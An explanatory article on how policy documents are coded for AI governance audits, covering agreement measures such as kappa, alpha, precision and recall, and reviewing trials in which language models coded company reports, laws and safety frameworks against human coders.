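# Can language models reliably code policy documents for AI governance audits?

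## What coding a policy document involves and how agreement is measured

Content analysis is a research method for turning texts into data. A coder reads a text, compares it with written definitions, and assigns labels, called codes, from a fixed list, either to single passages or to the whole document. The definitions and the rules for applying them make up the codebook. Communication researchers have long used the method on newspaper editorials, television news, advertisements and speeches. Coders may judge what category a piece of text belongs to, how prominent an attribute is in it, or how often something occurs (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*).

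AI governance documents can be coded in the same way. Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies produce new ones almost daily, and after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. An auditor who wants to know which companies promise outside testing, or which laws deal with biased systems, must first code these texts, and the findings can be no more reliable than the codes. Language models now code these documents in large numbers, but the methods for judging their work come from research on human coders. These methods are easiest to explain using a single sentence as an example.

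### From one clause to a score

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes two rounds of testing for a new model. "Maximal capability evaluations" test the most the model can do in dangerous areas, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether its protections are adequate. Amazon sets a threshold in each of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. If a model reaches a threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, Amazon promises, "we will not deploy the model" until it has found and installed additional ones.

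Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, coded this clause and the rest of the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management. Their codebook has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion, which produced 780 scores, using a seven-step scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A score of 0 means the company does not mention the subject of the criterion, 25% means it addresses it partially and with sparse detail, and 75% means it addresses it well with minor gaps.

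A coder first has to choose the unit of analysis, the stretch of text that receives a code. SaferAI's unit is the whole framework. Amazon makes its promise not to deploy in similar words in four places, and all four passages serve as evidence for one score. If the unit were the sentence, the promise would count four times, and a company could look more committed than its rivals by repeating itself. But coding by sentence also lets a reader see exactly which words led to the code. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues faced this trade-off with their database of AI laws and policies, described in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. Their annotators decided whether each of 77 codes applied anywhere in a document, and the team noted that in a long document it may not be clear which parts justify which codes. They split very large and mixed laws, such as the annual US defense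 authorization act, into separate documents before coding, and had begun to code some others by section.

A good codebook entry names a code and explains when to apply it. For AGORA's code "Evaluation," for instance, annotators get a definition (requiring or encouraging the systematic evaluation of AI systems), a sample of legal text that would justify the code, and a list of words that may signal it, such as "audit," "red team" and "metric." General rules further limit coders' discretion. AGORA's annotators consider only the operative text of a law, stick to what it explicitly states or clearly and directly implies, and ignore material unrelated to AI. Under SaferAI's rules, a company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will." For example, SaferAI lowered a monitoring score for Google DeepMind after the company revised its framework to say that its safety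 case "may be updated if deemed necessary" instead of "will be updated."

Amazon's clause passes the test on verbs, but how much it counts towards a score depends on the criterion. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 25% for having a policy to put development on hold when safeguards fall short, because Amazon commits only to withholding deployment, not to halting development. Some of its wording also covers only public release, which leaves internal use open. The same sentence helped earn 75% under a criterion about protocols for go/no-go decisions, because together with other passages it shows who decides and on what basis. It also supported a score of 50% under a criterion about the standard that deployment safeguards must meet. These scores are consistent because each code answers a particular question from the codebook, and the same sentence can answer some questions better than others.

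Coders can still disagree. SaferAI's checklist for the 25% criterion begins with a commitment to "pausing development and/or deployment." A coder who took the "or" literally could give Amazon full credit on that item and mark it down only on the others, which cover the procedures for pausing development and for withdrawing a model already in use. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp.

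The coder then records the result. A usable record has the code, the supporting passage (the text quoted as evidence) and the rationale (the coder's stated reason). SaferAI published all three for every score. Its rationales and suggestions total over 100,000 words, on a little more than 100 pages of company documents. Where a company scored zero, the entry often reads "No relevant quotes found." This is harder to check than a quotation because the reader has to search the whole framework to confirm it.

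Finally the codes become a total. The criterion about putting development on hold carries 20% of the weight in a group of criteria on putting risk tolerance into practice. That group carries 65% of the dimension "risk analysis and evaluation," and each of the four dimensions carries a quarter of the overall score. The criterion therefore makes up

$$0.20 \times 0.65 \times 0.25 = 0.0325$$

or 3.25% of the total. Amazon's 25% on it contributes about 0.8 points to an overall score of 18%, and a coder who had chosen 50% would have added another 0.8. This is small, but Meta and Google DeepMind are only one point apart in the same ranking, so a few such choices can reorder companies.

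### What audits use the codes for

Some audits only produce a coverage map, which shows which topics each document covers and which topics none of them cover. AGORA provides one for laws and policies, with codes for risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance and fields of application. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation research group METR, lists components that recur across twelve company policies, such as capability thresholds, without scoring the companies. A coverage map needs little more than yes/no codes, and its most quotable results tend to be the gaps in coverage.

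Grading companies requires finer judgments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) proposes seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators, with letter grades from A to F, but does not apply them. SaferAI's study did apply its own criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would score 54%.

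The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and has looser rules. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Much of the evidence comes from outside policy documents, including benchmark results, news reports of incidents and answers to a company survey. Staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in every domain within their expertise. The experts used written grading scales but no fixed weights, so each could emphasize the indicators they thought critical. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

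The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence for its safety frameworks domain, but its own panel did the grading. Both audits place Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but they differ on the order of the next two companies. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C−. This difference is not clear evidence of coder disagreement, because companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments and the panel was free to weigh the indicators differently.

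An auditor can also check a company's documents against a law or standard by coding whether they contain each required element. Coding errors in such a check can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply frameworks that meet set criteria. Neither of the two audits checks compliance with a law or standard. The Future of Life Institute listed relevant provisions of the EU code, SB 53 and laws from New York and Illinois beside its indicators, but only as context for the reviewers, who could use their own judgment when grading.

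### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same codes. Hayes and Krippendorff distinguish stability, where a coder gives the same codes when repeating the work; reproducibility, where different coders following the same procedure give the same codes; and accuracy, where the codes match an accepted standard. They regard reproducibility as the strongest kind that researchers can feasibly test. To test it, coders must share the same written instructions and work independently. The texts should be a random sample of the material in question, or close to one, and the coders should be the sort of people others could find elsewhere. If only the people who wrote a codebook can apply it, their agreement is weak evidence that it explains the codes well enough for others to use.

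SaferAI used a careful process of scoring and review. One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team iterated until disagreements were minimal. But a reviewer who sees a proposed score and the reason for it is not coding independently, and a final consensus does not show how far apart two readers would have been at the start. The account of the scoring gives no agreement coefficient. Independent coding would have been especially useful for G42, which ranks third and whose framework SaferAI helped write, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. A strength of the study is that its criteria are published, so anyone can code the same frameworks again and compare individual scores.

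The Future of Life Institute had several graders assess the same companies, which is what measuring agreement requires. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider who sees a C cannot tell whether every grader gave a C or whether an A and an F were averaged.

Validity is the degree to which the codes measure what they are meant to measure. High reliability does not guarantee it. Two coders who mark every occurrence of the word "audit" as a commitment to outside auditing will agree almost perfectly, but both will be wrong about a sentence in which a company audits its suppliers. Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, warn against confusing reliability with validity, but say that reliability supports validity indirectly by making results reproducible. Low reliability has a stronger effect on validity.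 Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, observes that unreliable data lower the chance of reaching valid conclusions and leave researchers uncertain about what they are analyzing.

In a governance audit, validity also depends on what the auditor claims to have measured. SaferAI scores written commitments. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually publish them. A code for the commitment would be correct but would be a poor measure of xAI's conduct. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their criteria credit a company for having a process whether or not the process is any good. They use this to explain why AI Lab Watch, a rating that included research output and model cards, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at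 5%, while their own study had the two nearly level. Both sets of codes could be reliable even though they measure different things.

### Precision and recall

When an auditor has reference labels, human codes that serve as the standard for checking another coder, two further measures become available. Precision is the share of the codes a coder assigned that are correct. Recall is the share of the codes the coder should have assigned that the coder did assign:

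$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct marks}}{\text{all marks the coder made}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct marks}}{\text{all marks in the reference}}$$

Suppose 10 passages in a framework contain a commitment to outside testing. A cautious coder marks 4 passages, all correctly, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. An eager coder marks 30 passages, including all 10 that contain the commitment, for a precision of 33% and a recall of 100%. A coverage map based on the cautious coder's marks would show false gaps, and a compliance check based on the eager coder's marks could clear a company that never made the commitment. Which coder is better depends on the use and on whether someone will review the marks, since a reviewer can remove false marks much faster than find missing ones.

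Both measures treat the reference as true and count any difference from it as the coder's error, even though human coders also make mistakes. Agreement coefficients treat the two coders the same way, so they are the better choice when there is no reason to think one coder is more likely to be right.

### Kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of units to which two coders gave the same code. Hayes and Krippendorff call it "flawed in nearly all important respects." Their main complaint is that the scale has no usable zero, because coders who ignored the text would still agree on many units by chance, and the number of such agreements depends on the codes.

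Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts that luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed share of passages on which the two coders agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each marked passages at random but at their own observed rate. If one coder marks a share $a$ of the passages and the other a share $b$, then $P_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

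Suppose two coders read the same 100 passages and mark those that contain a commitment to outside testing. Each marks 10 passages, and they have 5 in common.

| | Second coder: marked | Second coder: not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: marked | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: not marked | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 passages, so raw agreement is 90%. Random marking at the same rates would have produced agreement on $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ of the passages. Hence

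$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} = 0.44$$

The coders would agree 82% of the time by chance alone, and their actual agreement is less than halfway from there to 100%.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement the coders showed and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the codes had no connection with the texts. For two coders and a yes/no code with no missing entries, this reduces to

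$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\, n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of codes assigned by both coders together, $o_{01}$ the number of passages on which they differ, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of "no" and "yes" codes in the pool. In the example there are 200 codes, 180 of them "no" and 20 "yes," and the coders differ on 10 passages:

$$\alpha = 1 - 199 \times \frac{10}{180 \times 20} = 0.45$$

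The two coefficients are nearly equal here because the coders marked equally often. They differ more when one coder marks more than the other. Suppose two coders differ on 20 of 100 passages. If each marks 20 passages and they share 10, kappa is 0.375 and alpha is 0.378. If instead one marks 10 passages and the other marks 30, including all of the first coder's 10, they still differ on 20 passages and make 40 marks in total, so alpha stays at 0.378. Kappa rises to 0.41, although the second coder is clearly applying a laxer standard. Hayes and Krippendorff's main objection to kappa is that its baseline depends on each coder's own marking rate, so systematic disagreement can inflate the result. The difference is modest in this case, but it is a reason to check how often each coder used a code before trusting a kappa.

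Alpha is also more flexible than Cohen's kappa, which works for two coders and unordered categories. Alpha allows any number of coders and missing entries, and can account for how far apart two codes are. It can therefore be used for a panel like the Future of Life Institute's, in which not every reviewer grades every domain. For ordered or numerical scales, Krippendorff weights each disagreement by a squared distance. On SaferAI's scale, treated as plain numbers, a disagreement between 0% and 100% counts sixteen times as much as one between 25% and 50%, because the distance is four times as large.

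The choice of distance can change whether coding looks reliable. Hayes and Krippendorff analyzed data from five coders who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the steps were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated categories, because most disagreements were only one step apart. An auditor who reports alpha for graded scores should therefore say which distance was used.

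Researchers customarily accept an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and do not rely on codes below 0.667. Hila and Hauser adopt these cut-offs from Krippendorff. For kappa they follow a more lenient convention, which counts 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement. A small sample can put a coefficient on the wrong side of a cut-off by chance. In the newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval for alpha was 0.71 to 0.81, with about a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70. Hayes and Krippendorff add that testing whether agreement is better than chance is irrelevant, since agreement can be far above chance and the codes still too unreliable to use.

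### Why rare codes make raw agreement misleading

The two coders who shared 5 of their 10 marks had a raw agreement of 90%. Whether that is a good result depends on prevalence, the share of passages to which a code truly applies. In each row below, the coders read 100 passages and disagree on 10 of them.

| Passages each coder marked | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
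| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When a code applies to about half the passages, 90% agreement just reaches the customary standard. In the bottom row, the coders did not mark any of the same passages, yet raw agreement is still 90% because it comes from passages that neither coder marked. Many of these are easy to leave unmarked, such as a passage about office security when the code is outside testing. A coder who marked nothing would agree 90% of the time with a colleague who marked 10 of the 100 passages, but recall and kappa would both be zero.

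Rare codes require very high raw agreement. If two coders each mark 10 of 100 passages, 7 of those passages must be the same for alpha to reach 0.667, which means 94% raw agreement. For alpha to exceed 0.80, 9 must be the same, which means 98%.

Codes in governance audits are often rare, because auditors look for practices that companies have not adopted. In SaferAI's study of twelve companies, seven scored 0% on internal audit, eight on having an executive risk officer, and nine on commitments to search for unknown risks. Two coders could agree on most of these scores by entering zero whenever they were in doubt.

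Some coefficients can be high even when coders disagree on most of the passages that either of them marked. Guilford's G, which is $2P_o - 1$ for a yes/no code, sets chance agreement at 50% however rare the code is. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize the family of measures that includes G for this assumption, because rarely used categories inflate the scores. With Gwet's AC1, a newer coefficient, the estimate of chance agreement falls as a code gets rarer. For the two coders who each marked 10 of 100 passages and had 5 in common, G is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88, while kappa is 0.44. Defenders of AC1 see kappa's low value as a paradox, since coders who agree on 90 of 100 passages seem reliable. Their objection is reasonable if every passage matters equally, but auditors usually care most about the few marked passages, and these coders agreed on 5 of the 15 that either of them marked.

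AGORA shows why the choice of agreement statistic matters. Arnold and colleagues tested reproducibility by having two separate pairs of annotators code 21 documents, and described the distribution of the codes as highly skewed. They reported a G of 91.4 on a scale of 100 and an AC1 of 0.83, with values for single codes as low as 71.4 and 0.43. These figures are probably mislabelled, because AC1 can never be lower than G for yes/no codes. They fit together exactly if 91.4 is the raw percentage of agreement and 0.83 is G, since G is twice the raw agreement minus 1, which gives 0.83 from 0.914 and 0.43 from 0.714. On that reading, the annotators agreed on about 91% of codes and disagreed about the worst code on 6 of the 21 documents. Neither figure measures agreement on the rare codes. A code that applies to one document in ten would appear about twice in 21 documents, so even a kappa would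 depend on a couple of cases.

Kappa and alpha are undefined when both coders give every document the same score, because calculating them would require dividing by zero. On three of SaferAI's 65 criteria, including a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, every company scored 0%. If two coders both gave all twelve companies a zero on one of these criteria, their raw agreement would be 100%, but neither coefficient could be calculated. An auditor can only learn whether coders recognize such a promise by giving them some texts that contain it.

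## Trials on AI governance documents

Since October 2025, researchers have published five trials in which people checked a language model's codes on AI governance material. Two trials covered companies' annual reports and other public documents, one covered laws and regulations, one covered policy documents compared in pairs, and one covered evidence of compliance with security controls. The results depend mostly on how demanding each codebook was. Models did well at deciding whether a passage mentions an AI risk. They agreed less with people about which risk it was, and the evidence is most limited for judgments of how thoroughly a document addresses a risk. People disagreed with each other on much the same questions.

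### Whether a passage mentions an AI risk

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. They collected 539 annual reports, policies and other documents from 200 companies. A search for 165 terms, such as "AI" and "prompt injection," produced 7,085 passages. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then coded each passage in two stages, first for whether the company acknowledged any AI risk and then, if it did, for which of 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 74 earlier classifications. General privacy concerns counted only if the company linked them to AI, and the views of outsiders, such as shareholders' proposals, did not count. For each risk, the model had to provide a supporting quotation and its confidence.

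Human coders checked the first stage by independently coding a random sample of 500 passages, stratified by whether a passage acknowledged any risk. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and each human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans. Every model-human pair therefore passed the lenient cut-off of 0.61 for substantial agreement, while the lowest-scoring pair of humans fell well below it.

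This pattern would mean that the model made fewer mistakes than the average human coder if all their errors were independent, but they probably are not, because a passage that uses risk language loosely can mislead the model and several people in the same way. The model may also get one kind of passage wrong every time it appears in the 7,085 passages. The kappas may also be inflated if stratifying made acknowledged risks more common in the sample than in the full set.

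For every company and every risk, a human reviewer checked the model's codes, the supporting passages and the original documents before making the final decision. But reviewers have more trouble catching risks the model missed than risks it marked wrongly. Such misses could inflate the main finding, that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The validation results include agreement but not recall, the share of acknowledged risks that the model found.

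Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, do give recall. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, they coded 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. A keyword search found 24,189 passages, to which Google's Gemini 3 Flash assigned one or more of six codes:

- **Adoption:** the company uses AI now.
- **Risk:** the company attributes a possible downside to AI.
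- **Vendor:** the passage names a supplier of AI.
- **Harm:** AI has already caused a specific incident.
- **General:** the passage is about AI but meets none of these definitions.
- **None:** the keyword was a false hit, such as "ML" for megalitres in a water company's report.

The trial compared the model's codes with reference labels for 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The kappas in the last column are not in the paper, but they can be estimated from the other figures.

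| Code | Passages in the reference | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 147 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Risk | 101 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Vendor | 33 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| General | 159 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| None | 165 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Harm | 0 | 0.00 | undefined | 0 |

The kappa of 0.85 for risk is near the top of the range that Saeri and colleagues found, although the two trials used different models, codebooks and samples. The model's coding of adoption looks much worse, since only 147 of the roughly 250 passages it marked as adoption belonged there.

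One reason may be that the codebook's definition of adoption depends on fine distinctions. It counts a current pilot project but not a plan for one, and it counts "exploring" AI only if work is already under way. Jaworski and Sutton also set a low threshold for keeping codes. The model gave each code a confidence between 0 and 1, and they kept those at 0.2 or above, a level their prompt describes as a "faint/implicit signal." A higher threshold would probably have removed many incorrect codes, but also some correct ones.

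The reference contained no true cases for the harm code, so all 40 passages the model marked with it were false positives. Without true cases, the trial cannot show whether the model would recognize a real incident.

In the full run, the classifier gave the harm code to only nine of the 24,189 passages. Jaworski and Sutton read these nine and judged that five described real incidents. At the rate seen in the validation, the full run would have produced about 2,000 harm codes. The most likely explanation for this gap is that the validation and the full run used different versions or settings of the classifier. If so, the precision and recall figures are for a somewhat different classifier from the one that produced the published trends.

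A single annotator produced the reference labels. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed every disagreement between these labels and the model's codes, and settled on the codes they judged correct. This review can fix the annotator's oversights, but it mostly moves the reference labels towards the model's codes. Passages that both the annotator and the model got wrong were never reviewed, and a reviewer who can see the model's answer may find it easier to accept. Both effects make precision and recall look better than they would against labels fixed in advance. Without a second annotator, there is also no measure of agreement between human annotators to compare the model with.

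The 474 passages come from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024. The paper's most striking trend is the rise in the share of reports mentioning AI risk, from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The validation provides little evidence of accuracy in the early years, when the code was rare and each false positive had a larger effect on the share. It also didn't test reports from smaller companies. Jaworski and Sutton acknowledge both gaps.

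### Which risk it is

Once a passage mentions a risk, the coder has to name it, and several codes may apply at once. Both teams measured agreement on these sets of codes with Jaccard similarity, the number of codes two coders have in common divided by the number of different codes they used between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Saeri and colleagues illustrate their coding with a passage in which Intel writes that language models may amplify biases, and that people can manipulate them into spreading "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks." The passage has two codes, discrimination and fraud. A second coder could choose only discrimination, or choose both and add disinformation, which is also on the list, without being clearly wrong. The similarity to the original coding would be 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

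The table shows these results alongside those for the simpler decisions. It also includes a second exercise by Saeri and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 coded whether companies reported any measures against AI risks ("mitigations") and, if so, which measures.

| Trial | Decision | Measure | Model and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Any AI risk | Kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
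| Saeri and colleagues | Which of 24 risks | Jaccard | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Any mitigation | Kappa | 0.64–0.87 | 0.56–0.84 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Which mitigation | Presumably Jaccard | 0.25–0.48 | 0.24–0.42 |
| Jaworski and Sutton | Which of six mention types | Jaccard | 0.73 | Not measured |
| Jaworski and Sutton | Which type of AI adopted | Jaccard | 0.41 | Not measured |
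| Jaworski and Sutton | Which of ten risk categories | Jaccard | 0.33 | Not measured |

Kappa and Jaccard similarity are different scales, so comparing a kappa of 0.64 with a similarity of 0.51 does not show how much harder the second decision was. Jaworski and Sutton used the same measure throughout, and the score fell from 0.73 to 0.33. Part of that drop may be because about a third of the passages were false keyword hits, which the model nearly always recognized and which raised the average for mention types.

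A similarity as low as 0.33 can arise in a fairly harmless way. If the annotator names one category and the model names the same one plus two others, the similarity is exactly 1/3. Jaworski and Sutton report that the model did tend to assign more categories than the annotator had at first, and that many of the extra ones were valid. Their prompt encouraged this by telling the model to assign a category with a low score, rather than leave it out, when a passage only vaguely connected AI to that risk area. For example, the prompt treats a board's adoption of new governance standards for "AI and cybersecurity risk" as a weak mention of cybersecurity risk, but an annotator could reasonably see no risk category there. The average does not separate disagreements of this kind from plain errors.

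Saeri and colleagues got better agreement with 24 risks than Jaworski and Sutton did with ten, so the number of categories cannot be the whole explanation. Overlap between categories may matter more. In the ten-category list, cybersecurity includes fraud carried out with AI, and information integrity includes deepfakes. The prompt's example answer for a sentence about deepfakes used to defraud clients is cybersecurity alone, but a coder who added information integrity would also be following the definitions.

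Jaworski and Sutton also tested whether their list left anything out by letting the model invent its own categories for 100 risk mentions. It succeeded on 96 and produced 107 different labels. After the team merged these by hand, every theme fitted within the ten categories, which is good evidence that the list is complete. It doesn't show that coders can tell the categories apart, and getting 107 labels from 96 mentions is some reason to doubt that they can.

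For mitigations, the two human coders agreed with each other no better than the model agreed with either of them. Saeri and colleagues attributed this to an unfinished taxonomy, whose categories were hard to distinguish, and to companies that wrote too little about their measures for anyone to classify them. They dropped the detailed codes and reported only that 71 of the 100 largest companies described at least one mitigation. This was the right decision, because a better model would not have helped where the codebook and the text were too unclear for people to code consistently.

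Agreement also cannot reveal when all coders apply a category too broadly. One of the five risks that companies acknowledged most often was the "devaluation of human creativity," defined as AI reproducing human work and so destabilizing the economic and social systems that depend on it. A statement by the Japanese trading house Itochu about cloned voices depriving performers of income fits this definition well. But the published examples also include Disney's warning that copyright protection for AI-generated material is uncertain, and Qualcomm's warning that using AI could cost it intellectual property rights. Both companies are worried about their own property, not about human work losing its value. The category was broad from the start because its search terms included "AI and copyright" and "AI and intellectual property," and a human reviewer approved the final codes. A reader who takes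 the category's name literally would overestimate how concerned large companies are about artists.

Codes that were never applied are hard to validate. Saeri and colleagues found no company that acknowledged power centralization, the concentration of power among those who control AI, even though experts rated it among the most severe risks. The result is plausible, because few companies have a reason to raise the subject in an annual report. But the 500 ordinary passages used for validation are unlikely to contain such a rare case, so they give little idea whether the model would have recognized one.

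### How thoroughly a document covers a risk

The largest project to code governance documents uses the same 24 risks but requires a graded judgment about each document as a whole. It is a collaboration between the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which maintains AGORA, a database of laws and policies. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted the project on AGORA documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025). According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, selected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to code more than 950 documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an April 2026 update that covers more than 1,000 documents and adds codes for a law's legislative status, the stages of the AI lifecycle it addresses and the kinds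 of system it applies to.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, reproduce the rubric for the risk codes:

| Score | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| 1, no coverage | No mention of the risk |
| 2, minimal coverage | A brief mention of no more than a few sentences, without specific mitigations or governance measures |
| 3, good coverage | Comprehensive measures with clear procedures, typically a paragraph or more |

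The rubric combines length with content, so some passages fit neither a 2 nor a 3. A law that orders one specific test in a single sentence is too specific for a 2 but too brief for a 3, while two paragraphs of concern without any measures are too long for a 2 but too vague for a 3.

Under a scoring note, a document covers a risk only if it addresses the risk itself. For instance, "governance failure" means rules and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. A law that creates an oversight board is an act of governance, but it covers governance failure only if it explains how such oversight might break down.

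The model seems to have had trouble with this rule. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the team warns that the model over-attributes coverage when a document contains governance-related language, and that users should take the scores as "indicative of broad patterns rather than precise measurements." This bias matters because nearly all governance documents contain such language. CSET's summary of the pilot listed governance failure first among the most covered risks. A later list from the MIT AI Risk Initiative places it second, behind security vulnerabilities.

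The team may have reduced the problem in between. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a post in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, summarized the April 2026 report. According to the post, the researchers switched from a five-point scale to the three-point one because it was more reliable, and changed the prompts to make the model less overconfident. The post also lists governance failure as a risk that the model still assigns too often. This account is second-hand, but the simpler scale would fit the pattern in the other trials.

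Neither CSET's summary nor Hung and colleagues' description of the pilot gives a figure for any of the five models' agreement with the reviewers, so readers cannot tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chosen model, won narrowly or by a wide margin. Six documents is also a very small sample for choosing a model to code rare risks. Ten of the 24 risks in Hung and colleagues' data appear in fewer than one document in ten, so for each of these risks, a random set of six documents would more likely than not contain no example. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a March 2026 snapshot of AGORA, describes a systematic validation study as "ongoing." In the meantime, the team spot-checks codes and uses the errors it finds to improve the tool.

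Other researchers are already using the codes. Hung and colleagues compared the codes for 684 US federal documents with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable different sectors are to each risk. They measured breadth, the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of those mentions that are scored 3. They found that socioeconomic and environmental risks receive little attention, and that no risk is covered well in more than half of the documents that mention it. The mismatch between vulnerability and coverage was largest in finance and health care.

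Errors in the model's codes would affect these findings differently. If the model tends to code risks as covered when they are not, the true coverage of neglected risks is even lower, and the finding that few documents mention environmental harm (38 of 684) still holds. By contrast, the mistake described in the project's own warning could inflate the figures for governance failure, which the model found in 267 documents, more than any other risk except security vulnerabilities, and scored 3 in 107 of them. The findings about depth depend on the distinction between a 2 and a 3, where the rubric is least clear. Hung and colleagues list their reliance on the model's codes as a limitation, and call for more extensive validation and for ways to account for classification uncertainty in the estimates.

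Hung and colleagues' appendix also contains a clerical error that may have done as much damage as a coding error. In the taxonomy, risk 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and risk 4.3 is fraud and scams. The appendix keeps the definitions in that order but swaps the names, so "fraud" has the definition of weapons and vice versa. It lists 160 documents for 4.2 and 112 for 4.3. If the model coded by the definitions, the 160 documents counted under fraud are about cyberattacks and weapons. This would undermine one of the paper's main examples, that only 20% of documents on fraud mention finance, a sector that experts rated extremely vulnerable to it. That gap would be worrying if the documents were about fraud, but much less surprising if they were about weapons.

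### Scores on a longer scale

Two trials had models score documents on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to compare the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents. The models scored each pair under 15 headings, such as red-teaming and data quality, from 0 for mostly different content to 5 for nearly identical content. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs under the same headings, for a total of 30 comparisons.

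On average, a model's score differed from a researcher's by between 1 and 2 points. Two points separate "partial overlap" from "slight overlap," which is enough to change what an auditor would write about a pair of documents. The size of the difference depended more on the model than on the researcher.

The published scores suggest that the three researchers agreed only moderately with each other, although Semitsu and colleagues describe their agreement as high. All three gave the same score in only 8 of the 30 comparisons, and pairs of researchers differed by about 0.8 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha, with the scores treated as plain numbers, is 0.65, just below the cut-off of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The models' scores still differed more from the researchers' scores than the researchers' scores did from each other, but at the lower end of the range the gap is small.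 Some of the apparent model error comes from the difficulty of judging how similar two policies are.

The trial also tested only the last step, the scoring. ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted the relevant activities from each document and sorted them under the 15 headings, and nobody checked its output for errors. If it found nothing under a heading for one of the documents, the rules set the similarity to 0, so a missed passage would have looked like a difference in policy. The researchers scored from these extracts and from summaries and comparisons written by a model, so their scores could match one another's, or a model's, even if this material misrepresented a document.

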